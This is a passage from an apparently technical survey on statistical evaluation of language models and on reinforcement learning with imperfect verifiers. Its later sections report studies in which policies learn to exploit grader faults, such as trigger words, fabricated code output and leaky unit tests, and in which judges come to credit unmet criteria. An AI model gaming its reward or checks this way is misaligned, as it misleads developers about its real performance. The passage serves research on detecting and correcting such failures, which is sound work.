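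| A and C | 7 points | 0.0001 | 0.0056 | yes |
| A and B | 5 points | 0.0036 | 0.0063 | yes |
| B and C | 2 points | 0.14 | 0.0071 | no |

A is first, D is last, and B and C could each be second or third.

When a grader scores the models, significance tests need the corrected gaps between models and their full standard errors, because tests on raw verdicts treat the grader's bias as a real difference. Arawjo found that, for several measures of agreement on numerical scores, false positives were most common when judges and people agreed almost perfectly, plausibly because a consistent judge adds little noise, so even a small bias becomes statistically significant. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) builds rank sets from corrected estimates. It counts one model as better than another only if the whole interval for their difference is above zero,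 and the intervals are wide enough to cover all pairs at once.

Related tasks require a further correction. *Transport-Safe Evaluation* simulated eight equally good systems on 40 software repositories with ten tasks each. Treating the 400 tasks as independent produced at least one false ranking in 18.8% of runs. Treating each repository as one unit, with Holm's correction, reduced this to 3.5%. If related questions made the standard errors in the four-model example a third larger, A's lead over B would no longer pass:

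| Model | Rank set, independent questions | Rank set, related questions |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1–2 |
| B | 2–3 | 1–3 |
| C | 2–3 | 2–3 |
| D | 4 | 4 |

The right unit of analysis depends on the claim. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026) ranked 15 models on 57 MMLU subjects, with 100 questions per subject and 100 wordings of the prompt. Treating each model's 570,000 answers as separate units gave each model a single rank. Treating each subject as one unit, which is appropriate if the claim extends to new subjects, left three models that could each be fourth. The paper also describes a test of whether a lead exceeds a margin that matters in practice. With a margin of 2 points, A's 5-point lead over B has a p-value of 0.053 even if the questions are independent, so the test would not show that the lead exceeds the margin.

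*Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) distinguishes rank sets for one model from rank sets for all models at once. A developer who wants to know only its own model's rank needs to correct just for comparisons that include that model, which gives a narrower set. A leaderboard needs rank sets for all models at once, because readers choose which model to look at after seeing the results.

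Resampling the questions, ranking the models each time and reporting the range of ranks is simpler than using pairwise tests, but unreliable. *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026) reports simulations with tied models in which these intervals contained the true ranks only 66% of the time, compared with 98% for intervals built from pairwise tests.

### Looking at the results early

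Evaluators often check the standings during a test and stop when the result looks clear. Ordinary confidence intervals are designed for one look at a sample size chosen in advance, and each further look adds another chance that the interval will miss the true score. *Transport-Safe Evaluation* simulated 200 audits, checking a 95% interval after each of up to 3,000 agent runs. The true score stayed inside the interval at every check in only 53.5% of the audits.

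Standard rank sets also become less reliable when the ranking is checked repeatedly. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Rank Confidence Sequences*, simulated six equally good models on 2,000 questions and checked the ranking 200 times. Standard rank sets made at least one false claim in 30% to 51% of the simulations, depending on the test used. With one planned check, the rate was below 4%.

Khosravi and Huo's alternative measures evidence with imaginary bets. For each pair, a gambler starts with one unit and stakes a fixed fraction of the current capital on A beating B on the next question. The capital grows when only A is right, shrinks when only B is right and otherwise stays the same. If A is no better than B, the bets are fair or unfavourable, and the chance that the capital ever reaches 20 units is at most 1 in 20, however often anyone checks. With 12 comparisons, a simple correction raises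 the threshold from 20 units to 240. Their full method requires less evidence because it tests whole orderings of the models. It made a false claim in 1.6% of the simulations with six equal models.

Continuous checking can require more questions than a single planned test. With an open-ended supply of questions, the bets on A against B would typically take about 1,000 questions to reach 240, roughly twice as many as one planned test would need with the same correction for 12 comparisons. On a fixed benchmark the difference can be small, because the remaining questions limit how much the gap can still change. Halfway through the questions, the continuous method certified at least as many pairs as the strongest single-look method on five of six benchmarks.

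Early stopping can then save a lot of computation. The method needed 6.2% of the full evaluation to settle which of 395 models belonged in the top three on MMLU, because most models were far from the boundary. Among the twenty best models, however, it had certified only half of the true pairwise orderings on MMLU halfway through the evaluation, and none on ARC-Challenge, a science test. The method accounts for repeated checks of the results but takes the recorded scores as given, so the evaluator still has to correct the grader's errors.

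An evaluator who doesn't need to stop early can avoid all this by fixing the number of questions in advance and testing once.

### What to report

Arawjo cites a review of more than 400 benchmark papers in which only 16% reported any statistics. Fiedler proposes a checklist for evaluations that use judges. Extended to cover audits, ranks and stopping, it asks a report to state:

1. whether the claim concerns these questions or new ones like them, and whether it is about a score or an order;
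2. which grader and instructions the evaluator used, and whether the scores are raw or corrected, and by which method;
3. how many outputs of each model have labels, who labelled them, and each output's chance of selection;
4. the grader's sensitivity, FPR and J for each model, with intervals for these and for the differences between models;
5. intervals for the scores and gaps, and whether they include uncertainty from the questions, the labels and repeated runs;
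6. rank sets, with their confidence level, the correction for multiple comparisons and the unit used for related tasks;
7. how often the evaluator looked at the results, and the rule for stopping.

If J is low or differs between models, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim instead of choosing the correction that gives the most favourable result. For the four models with related questions, the data would support this claim: "A is first or second, B is between first and third, C is second or third, and D is last, with 95% confidence for all four statements together, from one planned analysis of 500 questions."

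## Training on a reward that errs at random

When a grader's verdicts serve as rewards, each error changes the policy that generates the next answers. Random errors mostly slow training, up to a threshold that again depends on J. Systematic errors can do far more damage because a policy can learn to exploit them. "Positive" means "correct" below.

### From a group of verdicts to an update

In reinforcement learning from a verifier, the policy writes several answers to the same question, and the verifier gives each a reward of 1 or 0. Training makes the answers that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. An answer's *advantage* is its reward minus that average. The widely used algorithm GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) also divides the advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, but a variant, Dr. GRPO, does not.

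Subtracting the group's average reward cancels the FPR. Suppose the FPR is 20%, the FNR is 10% and the policy answers half of the questions correctly. Correct answers earn 0.9 on average and wrong ones earn 0.2, so the group's average is 0.55 and the average advantages are +0.35 and −0.35. A perfect verifier would give +0.5 and −0.5, so the signal is 0.7 times as strong. This factor is J, the difference between the average reward for correct answers (1 − FNR) and for wrong ones (FPR). Gaps between scores shrink by the same factor.

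GRPO's division changes the strength of the signal further:

difference in average advantage = J / σ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the observed rewards. In the example, the errors barely change σ. But once the policy is right 95% of the time, they raise σ from 0.22 to 0.34, and the signal falls to 45% of its strength without errors, instead of 70%.

### Learning, drift and collapse

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what this signal does over a whole training run. In the simplest version of their analysis, each answer is either right or wrong, and p is the share of wrong answers to a question. With small update steps and a learning rate η,

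rate of change of p = −η × (J / σ) × [p × (1 − p)]²

Every factor except J is positive, so the sign of J alone sets the direction of learning. Wrong answers disappear over training when J is above 0 and become dominant when it is below 0. When J is 0, the policy only drifts at random. The last factor makes learning fastest on questions of medium difficulty. It is zero on questions the policy never gets right, because there is no correct answer to reward.

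Rad and colleagues summarise this as "rate, not fate", meaning that noise delays the result but doesn't change it as long as J is positive. They estimate that a J of 0.5 roughly doubles the number of steps, but their equations imply a larger delay late in training. With clean rewards, the remaining error eventually shrinks as 1/t², where t is the number of steps. With any false negatives, it shrinks only as 1/t, so halving the error takes twice as many steps in total instead of 1.4 times as many.

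To test the threshold, they trained Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO on 10,239 Python problems, randomly flipping the test suite's verdicts independently for each answer. They ran each setting five times, for 1,410 steps per run. The table shows average accuracy on 594 other problems. The untrained model solved about 12.8% of these.

| J | FPR | FNR | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
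| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The direction of learning changes at the predicted point, but the collapse at J = −0.1 is much larger than such a weak signal would suggest. A possible reason, according to Rad and colleagues, is that a deteriorating policy may write longer answers, and the training software gives no reward to answers that exceed the length limit. This would add false negatives and lower J further.

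The runs were too short to show that noise leaves final accuracy unchanged. After two passes through the data, every noisy run was behind the clean one, which is the comparison that matters to a developer with a fixed budget.

At a J of 0.3, training with only false positives solved about eight fewer of the 594 problems than training with only false negatives. Rad and colleagues connect this to the late-stage rates, but by those rates the setting with only false positives should have done better. The early stage explains the result better. At the untrained model's 12.8% accuracy, J/σ is 1.56 with only false negatives and 0.68 with only false positives, because most answers are wrong and false positives among them add a lot of variance. J/σ is the same in both settings when the policy is right half the time, and above that accuracy false negatives do more harm.

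Gupta and Joshi list putting a verifier's precision first and maximising J as conflicting advice. The two may be compatible, because avoiding false positives matters most while the policy is weak.

### Flipping whole questions or single answers

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, flipped the verdicts on all four answers to each affected question. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 57,000 maths problems and tested it on MATH-500, where it scored about 5% before training. With verdicts flipped for 40% of questions, which makes J 0.2, its best score was 72.0%, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. Training failed when verdicts were flipped for 50% of questions, which makes J 0.

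These are peak scores, which can hide later declines. The low starting point also makes the policy seem to have learned more from the verdicts than it did. In another run, Lv and colleagues rewarded phrases such as "first, I need to" without checking any answers. Accuracy peaked at 70.2%, then declined as the answers grew too long. Most of the improvement therefore needed no information about which answers were correct. Peak accuracy was 5.6 points higher with clean verdicts than with the phrase reward, and 1.8 points higher with noisy verdicts.

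Llama-3.1-8B tolerated much less. Its MATH-500 accuracy dropped to 0 with 30% of questions flipped, although J was still 0.4.

Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) that trained on rewards from unit tests. Flipping the rewards for 10% of single answers lowered the best validation score by 3.0 to 4.7 points. When the rewards were instead flipped for whole groups of answers, the best score stayed within 2 points of the clean run, even with up to 15% of groups flipped. Lv and colleagues, however, expected flips of single answers to matter little, because some correct answers to each question would still earn a reward.

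The way GRPO calculates advantages may explain this. If all eight answers to a question are correct, their rewards are equal and the policy doesn't change. Flipping all eight rewards keeps them equal. Flipping each reward independently with a probability of 10% makes them unequal 57% of the time. If one reward is flipped, that correct answer gets an advantage of −2.6 and the others get +0.4. The resulting updates cancel on average, but they keep moving the policy at random, and they become more common as the policy improves. A tolerance for reward errors should therefore state whether the errors affect single answers or whole questions.

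### The same noise can reorder base models

Random grading errors that affect all models equally in an evaluation shrink the gaps between their scores but preserve their expected order. When models are trained on a reward with random errors, their order can change because some models learn better than others from a weak signal.

El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, trained several small models with Dr. GRPO on verdicts with known error rates, then measured their accuracy with correct verdicts. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the results were:

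| FPR and FNR | J | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1.0 | 52.8% | 52.2% | 48.9% |
| 10% and 20% | 0.7 | 51.0% | 39.5% | 39.7% |
| 30% and 40% | 0.3 | 52.6% | 24.9% | 34.2% |

Qwen3-4B finished 3 points ahead of the smaller Qwen model with clean rewards, but 9 points behind it at a J of 0.3. Its near tie with Llama-3.2-3B became a 28-point deficit. A team that compared base models by training each one with this verifier would reject Qwen3-4B because of the verifier's errors, even though the error rates were the same for all three models.

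Each figure comes from a single run. Two other settings in the same paper differ by up to 3.7 points even though they should be equivalent, as explained below, so the reversal at a J of 0.7 could easily be chance. The reversal at 0.3 is harder to attribute to chance. Across all models and error rates, uncorrected noise lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, with the largest loss for Llama-3.2-1B on GSM8K (school arithmetic problems) at a J of 0.1.

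Studies also disagree about whether Qwen or Llama models are more robust. Lv and colleagues found Qwen robust and Llama fragile, but in this study a Llama model was the most robust of the three. One model's tolerance therefore does not reliably predict another's, even within a family.

### Why training suffers well above J = 0

The fixed budget partly explains this. A run with a low J may be heading towards the same accuracy as a clean run but use up the budget before it gets as far.

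Extra training doesn't always close the gap, however. Many developers add a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty is a weight β times the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. With Dr. GRPO's advantages, the policy that best balances reward and penalty satisfies

final odds of a correct answer = starting odds × e^(J/β)

If β is 0.1, a policy that starts at 20% correct ends at 99.98% with clean rewards but at only 83% when J is 0.3, however long it trains. Rad and colleagues find a similar balance for GRPO. The penalty replaces the all-or-nothing outcome with a stable accuracy, which is above the starting accuracy when J is positive, equal to it when J is 0, and below it when J is negative.

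Gupta and Joshi name the penalty as one possible reason for the large losses in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, but it probably contributed little. El Mansouri and colleagues set β to 0.01, and at that weight the formula puts the example above 99.99% whether J is 1 or 0.3. The formula is idealised, since it treats each question separately and assumes unlimited training, but it suggests that most of the loss had other causes.

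Clipping, which standard implementations use to limit how much one update can change the probability of an output, is a stronger candidate. Rad and colleagues show that it has almost no effect when updates are small. El Mansouri and colleagues left it out of their main runs and tested it separately, in 50-step runs with Llama-3.2-1B on GSM8K. Under uncorrected noise, standard clipping raised accuracy by 5.7 to 6.8 points, while a very tight limit lowered it by 1.0 to 7.4 points. Standard clipping might therefore prevent much of the damage in the main table.

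The model's prior, meaning its behaviour before this training, also matters. A policy that is right 5% of the time, with a verifier that flips 30% of single verdicts, earns only 11% of its rewards for correct answers. The average update still favours correct answers, because J is positive, at 0.4. But each update uses a limited number of answers, so random variation can outweigh a signal that weak.

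The training algorithm may have been a further problem for the fragile Llama run in the study by Lv and colleagues. The run used PPO, an older algorithm that subtracts a second network's predicted reward from each answer's reward, instead of the group's average. If a model gets all four answers to a flipped question wrong, which happens more often with weak models, all four earn a reward of 1. Subtracting the group average would leave zero, but subtracting a predicted reward may not, so the update can reinforce all four wrong answers.

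### When random rewards appear to work

If rewards are completely random, J is 0 and the policy should learn nothing, but Shao and colleagues (2025) reported an exception. According to Gupta and Joshi, random rewards raised the MATH-500 accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and the gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer mathematics competition. Gupta and Joshi describe three competing explanations.

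Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to clipping. Qwen2.5-Math often reasons in the style of computer code, which works well on these problems, and in their account clipping amplifies such existing habits even when the rewards carry no information. Clipping can do this because it leaves common choices more room to grow. If each update can raise a word's probability by at most 20% of its current value, a word at 0.90 can rise to 1, but a word at 0.05 can rise only to 0.06.

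Wu and colleagues (2026) instead attribute the gains from random rewards to contamination, meaning that the test problems were in the model's training data. In their view, training with random rewards helps the model recall answers it has already seen. When given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a benchmark they consider uncontaminated, only correct rewards produced stable gains.

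Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that clipping's bias is too small to provide a learning signal and that the strength of the starting model matters more. They report that random rewards also improved models outside the Qwen family, which a fault specific to Qwen's training data would not explain.

Contamination best explains the lack of gains on AIME 2025, but it doesn't explain why a random reward would bring out memorised answers. Clipping could explain that, but Rad and colleagues also used clipping, and their Qwen2.5-3B gained only 0.6 points on code at a J of 0. Because their model and task were different, this result shows only that clipping doesn't guarantee a gain. The studies behind the three explanations also differ in models, prompts and clipping. To distinguish between the three explanations, researchers would have to train the same set of models with and without clipping,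 then test them on problems written after the models' training data ends.

Shao and colleagues also trained on labels that were supposed to be entirely wrong and came within 5% of the clean result on MATH-500. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, call such findings invalid. One problem is that some of the labels meant to be wrong may be correct. According to Gupta and Joshi, 16.4% of the labels that Zhu and Kang built from a model's rejected answers were correct. But Zhu and Kang also mistakenly describe the result of Lv and colleagues as learning from random rewards. J was still 0.2 in that experiment, so the rewards were not random.

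A model can improve after training even if the verifier was inaccurate, so Gupta and Joshi recommend including a run with random rewards as a baseline. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, this baseline accounts for almost three-quarters of the improvement, and the remaining 7.7 points depended on correct verdicts.

### Correcting the reward for known error rates

A developer who knows the verifier's error rates can try to undo their effect. The *backward correction* applies the Rogan–Gladen formula to each reward:

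corrected reward = (reward − FPR) / J

With an FPR of 20% and an FNR of 10%, an accepted answer gets a reward of 1.14 and a rejected one gets −0.29. Correct answers therefore average 1 and wrong ones average 0, as they would with a perfect verifier. However, the variance of the reward increases as J (1 − FPR − FNR) falls. At an FPR of 40% and an FNR of 50%, the two rewards become 6 and −4.

GRPO cancels this correction completely, because subtracting the group's average removes the constant and dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, Cai and colleagues apply the correction at a later step to avoid this. El Mansouri and colleagues keep the corrected reward but divide it by an estimate of the standard deviation that clean rewards would have.

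El Mansouri and colleagues also ran the correction with GRPO's ordinary normalisation, which makes the updates algebraically the same as in uncorrected GRPO, so the results should differ only through rounding. In three comparisons, the accuracies differed by 0.3, 0.8 and 3.7 points. They interpret the largest difference, a drop, as evidence that this partial correction does harm, but it more likely shows how much single runs vary.

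With Dr. GRPO, they tested the full correction on rewards from two existing reward models, estimating the error rates from labelled examples. Accuracy on GSM8K was:

| Policy | Reward model | J | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | RLHFlow | 0.46 | 72.6% | 74.9% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | AceMath | 0.59 | 70.9% | 73.2% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | RLHFlow | 0.46 | 64.0% | 68.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | AceMath | 0.59 | 52.5% | 59.2% |

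All four runs improved, but the reason is unclear. Dr. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, which cancels all of the correction except division by J, and J is the same for every question. Dividing by J gives the reward more weight relative to the penalty for moving away from the starting model, but adds no information about which verdicts are wrong. An uncorrected run with a weaker penalty might do as well. With artificial noise at an FPR of 10% and an FNR of 20%, the corrected Llama-3.2-1B reached 71.0%, compared with 65.7% when trained on clean rewards. A better balance between reward and penalty could explain why it beat the clean-reward run, but noise removal could not.

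The table also shows that J is an imperfect guide to choosing a verifier, since AceMath has the higher J but both policies did better with RLHFlow. El Mansouri and colleagues created the errors in their calibration set by altering correct answers, and the policy's own mistakes may be different. A developer also has to re-estimate J as the policy changes during training.

Cai and colleagues also derive a *forward correction*, which needs only the FNR. It gives accepted answers a weight equal to the FNR and rejected answers a weight of FNR − 1. With an FNR of 10%, the weights are 0.1 and −0.9. The average weight for correct answers is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0, so training neither rewards nor penalizes them on average. The average for wrong answers is −J, so training makes them less likely, and correct answers gain the probability that wrong ones lose. The forward correction suits rule-based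 checkers, and the rechecks of rejected answers described earlier can supply the FNR during training.

Gupta and Joshi report that when Cai and colleagues made the checker reject correct answers in certain formats, the forward correction reached 31.2% accuracy, compared with 20.4% without it. With real verifiers, the gains over a rule-based reward were 1.2 to 2.8 points. Uncorrected noise also damaged abilities outside the training task. In one case, Llama-3.2-3B's score on the science test ARC-Challenge fell from 73.9% to 43.9%. A developer who tracks only accuracy on the training task would miss such a loss.

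## Training on a reward whose errors follow a pattern

A policy can learn to produce or avoid the word, format or length that causes a systematic error, whereas it can't influence random errors. As it learns, the verifier's error rates change, so rates measured before training no longer predict the result. Below, "positive" means "correct", or "criterion met" where a judge applies a marking scheme.

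### How a small error rate grows

Suppose a verifier is perfect except that it accepts any answer containing a certain word, the *trigger*. At the start, 20% of the policy's answers are correct, and 10% of the wrong ones contain the trigger. The FPR is therefore 10%, the FNR is 0 and J is 0.9, which would be excellent if the errors were random. But an answer with the trigger always earns a reward of 1, so training makes the trigger more common. Once all answers contain it, the FPR is 100% and J is 0. Every answer to a question then gets the same reward, so the advantages are zero and learning stops.

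Training has the opposite effect on false negatives. If the verifier rejects correct answers in a certain format, the policy gets more reward by avoiding that format, so the false negative rate falls.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested both cases on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, for which a program can compute the true reward. They trained two models for 500 steps with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, and planted one kind of error in each run. The table shows accuracy on 500 new sums:

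| Planted error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Random, FPR 50% | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Random, FNR 50% | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything with a certain polite opening word | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything with the name of a programming language | 0.6% | 2.0% |

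Random errors and the format rule mostly delayed learning, although OLMo finished 13.5 points lower with a random false negative rate of 50%. The planted false positives did lasting damage. When the verifier accepted approximate answers, its false positive rate rose to nearly 100% by about step 50, and learning stalled.

The two trigger words had different effects because the policy learned a different habit with each. With the polite word, it opened its answers politely and kept its mostly correct reasoning, while with the programming language, it wrote code and then made up the code's output. The pattern was the same across three random seeds and in a model with 32 billion parameters.

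The Qwen model's score rose from 20.6% before training to a plateau of 64.3%, but much of that gain may come from less random answers. The untrained model scored 53.3% when sampled at a lower temperature.

The initial error rate predicted these outcomes poorly. In one test, Egashira and colleagues halved the range of approximate answers that the verifier accepted by excluding those on one side of the right answer. This lowered the initial FPR but gave worse results, especially for OLMo, probably because the rewards pushed the policy to overestimate or underestimate. In another test, the verifier rejected every answer in English, so its FNR started close to 100%. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, OLMo learned to write answers that the language detector misclassified, and both then improved at arithmetic.

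The same fault can also ruin training for one policy and be harmless for another. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never wrote the name of the programming language during training, so the verifier's false positive rate stayed at 0 and the run matched the clean run.

### Frequency and advantage

Egashira and colleagues explain the difference between a plateau and a collapse with two quantities measured before training, how often the trigger appears and its *conditional advantage*. The conditional advantage is the average advantage of outputs that contain the trigger, calculated from the true reward. It is positive if answers with the trigger are correct more often than other answers to the same question. Gupta and Joshi multiply the two quantities and say the loss of accuracy follows the product.

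Suppose a policy writes 100 answers to a question and 20 are correct, so the true reward has a standard deviation of √(0.2 × 0.8), or 0.4. Compare two possible triggers:

| | Trigger A | Trigger B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers containing it | 12 | 8 |
| Correct answers among these | 4 | 0 |
| FPR | 8/80 = 10% | 8/80 = 10% |
| Conditional advantage | (4/12 − 0.20)/0.4 = +0.33 | (0/8 − 0.20)/0.4 = −0.50 |
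| Frequency × advantage | 0.12 × 0.33 = +0.04 | 0.08 × (−0.50) = −0.04 |

Both triggers give an FPR of 10% and a J of 0.9. But if the policy learns to put the trigger in every answer, and answers with the trigger stay as accurate as before, its accuracy ends at 33% with A and 0% with B. The product equals the covariance between the trigger and correctness, divided by the standard deviation of the true reward, so its sign shows whether rewarding the trigger tends to reward correct work or mistakes.

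Egashira and colleagues trained OLMo with about 60 ordinary three-word phrases as triggers, one per run, and describe four of the runs in detail:

| Phrase | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Product | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describes an addition step | 12.1% | +0.27 | +0.033 | 0.68 |
| Introduces the first addition | 5.1% | +0.21 | +0.011 | 0.72 |
| Offers to check the work | 5.9% | −0.14 | −0.008 | 0.89 |
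| Repeats part of the instructions | 12.8% | −0.13 | −0.017 | 0.02 |

The run with the most negative product collapsed, and its policy repeated its instructions instead of answering. But the product does not rank the phrases by damage. The phrase with a slightly negative product did no visible harm, while both phrases with positive products lowered the result by about 0.2 from the roughly 0.9 that clean training reaches. Reading the two factors separately is more useful. The sign of the advantage shows whether exploiting the trigger leads to a plateau or a collapse, and the frequency shows whether a harmful trigger is likely to spread.

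A trigger's frequency matters because the extra reward for using it shrinks as the policy improves. At the start, the trigger raises an answer's expected reward from about 0.2 to 1. Once ordinary answers are right 90% of the time, it adds only 0.1, so the policy may never learn to use a rare trigger.

The same arithmetic explains the results when the verifier accepted the programming-language trigger only some of the time. The code answers were nearly always wrong, so at an acceptance rate of 50% they earned about 0.5. Ordinary answers earn more than that once they are right over half the time, which is why the policy did not exploit the trigger. At 80%, Qwen's accuracy started to collapse, then recovered after about step 100 but stayed below the clean run. Gupta and Joshi attribute the result at 50% to a low conditional advantage, but that quantity depends only on true rewards, so it is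 the same at any acceptance rate and can't be the reason.

A developer can calculate the product only if they suspect a particular trigger and have the true rewards for a sample of outputs. The calculation therefore helps to assess a known fault in a verifier, but not to find an unknown one.

### Wrong labels from the model's own mistakes

Some systematic errors have no single trigger that works on every question. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on an answer key containing the model's own wrong answers. Average accuracy on five maths benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the labels were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were. The loss at 10% could be due to chance, but losses grew steadily with the share of wrong labels, and Zhu and Kang found no safe level.

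The training reward was 149% higher with the wrong labels than with correct ones, because the model already tended to give those wrong answers. Monitoring the reward therefore would not have revealed the problem.

The model trained with only wrong labels did about as well as one rewarded just for putting its answer in the right format, although by the J threshold it should have collapsed. J was negative because correct answers received no reward and some wrong answers received a reward of 1. A likely reason it didn't collapse is that the policy learns little about the next problem from a wrong answer to the last one, whereas a trigger word is rewarded on every problem.

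Single-attempt accuracy also understated the damage. The model trained on its own mistakes beat the untrained model when each had one attempt per problem, but when each had several attempts, the share of problems it solved was up to 6.1 points lower. Its answers were up to 24% shorter than those of the model trained on correct labels.

Corrections for known error rates did not help, even with the true rates, because they assume that errors don't depend on an answer's content. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* acknowledges this assumption.

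Real labelling errors did just as much harm. Zhu and Kang corrected 372 of 600 training questions from BIRD, the database benchmark whose labels caused problems for rankings. Five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower when trained on the original labels than on the corrected ones. The test set was a version of BIRD with its own errors corrected, so faulty test labels are unlikely to explain the gap.

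### Leaky tests

Wrong programs that pass weak tests did much less harm in a preregistered experiment. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained a small coding model on 250 Python tasks from MBPP under two reward settings. One setting based rewards on the original tests, about three per task, and the other on about 105 extra tests per task. Each setting had five runs of 400 steps.

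The copy with the original tests received 8.37 points more training reward than the other copy. On held-out tasks, which Zhang scored with extra tests, it finished 0.20 points behind. The upper confidence bound on this difference was 0.75 points, within the 1.5-point margin Zhang set in advance. However, training improved both copies by only 1.6 to 2.9 points, so a loss of 0.75 would be a large part of the gain.

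The policy had little to exploit because each gap in the tests was specific to one task. A wrong program that passes also earns the same reward as a correct one, so the update doesn't reinforce it more than a correct program in the same group. The update reinforces only wrong programs when every passing program in the group is a false positive. Across three model families, this happened in 12% to 14% of the groups with at least one passing program.

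Even there, the policy did not converge on a single way to fool the grader. On the task with the largest persistent leak, all 55 programs that Zhang confirmed as wrong were different, and untrained models already produced the same kinds of wrong output. The share of false positives among rewarded programs did not grow, even after 800 steps in two of the families, though the data for one of these two were too noisy to rule out a rise of about 4 points. All the models had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and a stronger policy might find more to exploit.

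A small audit of the untrained model's programs predicted which tasks would have high rates of false positives during training. For each task, Zhang sampled 16 programs and measured what share of those that passed the original tests failed the extra ones. This share had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the share of false positives among rewarded programs during training. On the tasks the audit flagged, 45.9% of rewarded programs were false positives, compared with 2.1% on the others. Repairing the 18 worst test suites would remove about half of the false positives.

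### How accurate a judge has to be

Developers would like a minimum accuracy for judges that supply rewards. Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *VerifyBench*, scored judges on 2,000 answers with human labels, then used four of them to train Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on maths problems. Half of the 2,000 answers are correct, so J is twice the accuracy minus 1. The last column follows Gupta and Joshi's summary of the results:

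| Judge | Accuracy | J | Policy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 61% | 0.22 | below its starting point |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 81% | 0.62 | below its starting point |
| Qwen3-4B | 92% | 0.84 | improved |
| gpt-oss-20b | 95% | 0.90 | improved |

If the errors had been random, a J of 0.62 would only have slowed learning, so the decline suggests that the policy learned from the pattern in the judge's errors.

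The results put the threshold somewhere between 81% and 92%, but they cover only one policy, four judges and one set of test answers. Qwen3-4B was good enough to train this policy, but its accuracy drops to 72% on a harder set of answers, on which strong judges disagree.

Other experiments contradict a general threshold. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models on medical, legal and financial questions, and used the F1 score to measure each judge's agreement with three frontier models. On hard medical questions, two judges had an F1 of about 0.76. Training with one of them, Gemma 4 26B, produced a policy that scored 0.34, as high as the policy trained with a larger Gemma judge whose F1 was 0.83. The other, Qwen3 8B, graded a policy that started as a copy of itself and ended below its starting score. A third judge, LFM2 24B, had an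 F1 of only 0.54 but still improved the 8B policy, though it left a 1.7B policy well below its starting score.

Plesner and colleagues did not run controlled repeats, so small differences between judges mean little. They conclude that agreement helps identify very weak judges but does not establish a universal threshold.

Agreement is an imperfect guide partly because it counts every verdict equally. The reward in these experiments was a weighted sum of criteria, so an error on a heavily weighted criterion changed the reward more. As with flipped verdicts, an error also matters less when it affects every answer to a prompt than when it affects only one.

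A verifier that is much more accurate on fixed outputs can also improve training only slightly. On VerifyBench, the rule-based checker Math-Verify scores 67%, while xVerify, a family of models trained as verifiers, scores 83% to 92%. Yet Gupta and Joshi report that training with xVerify's rewards improved results by only 0.8 points over training with Math-Verify's. Policies trained with Math-Verify learned to write answers in the format it accepts, which probably removed many of its false negatives.

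A judge's errors can also grow during training. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared GPT-4o-mini, which agreed with a panel of stronger models on 76% to 82% of verdicts, with GPT-OSS-120B, which agreed on 92%. As training went on, each judge credited responses with meeting criteria it had not credited before. On medical questions, Gupta and Joshi report, the share of these newly credited criteria that were in fact unmet grew from 39% to 65% with the weaker judge but showed no such trend with the stronger one. Measuring the judge's accuracy only before training would have missed this change.

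### When the reward picks the wrong checkpoint

Developers save copies of the policy during training, called checkpoints, and may keep the one with the highest reward. Checkpoints are different models, so a verifier can rank them wrongly if its error rates differ between them. A policy that learns to exploit the verifier creates such a difference. In this example, the FNR is 0 and the FPR rises as a trigger spreads:

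| Step | True score | FPR | Observed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.20 | 10% | 0.28 |
| 200 | 0.45 | 20% | 0.56 |
| 300 | 0.60 | 40% | 0.76 |
| 400 | 0.55 | 70% | 0.87 |
| 500 | 0.40 | 95% | 0.97 |

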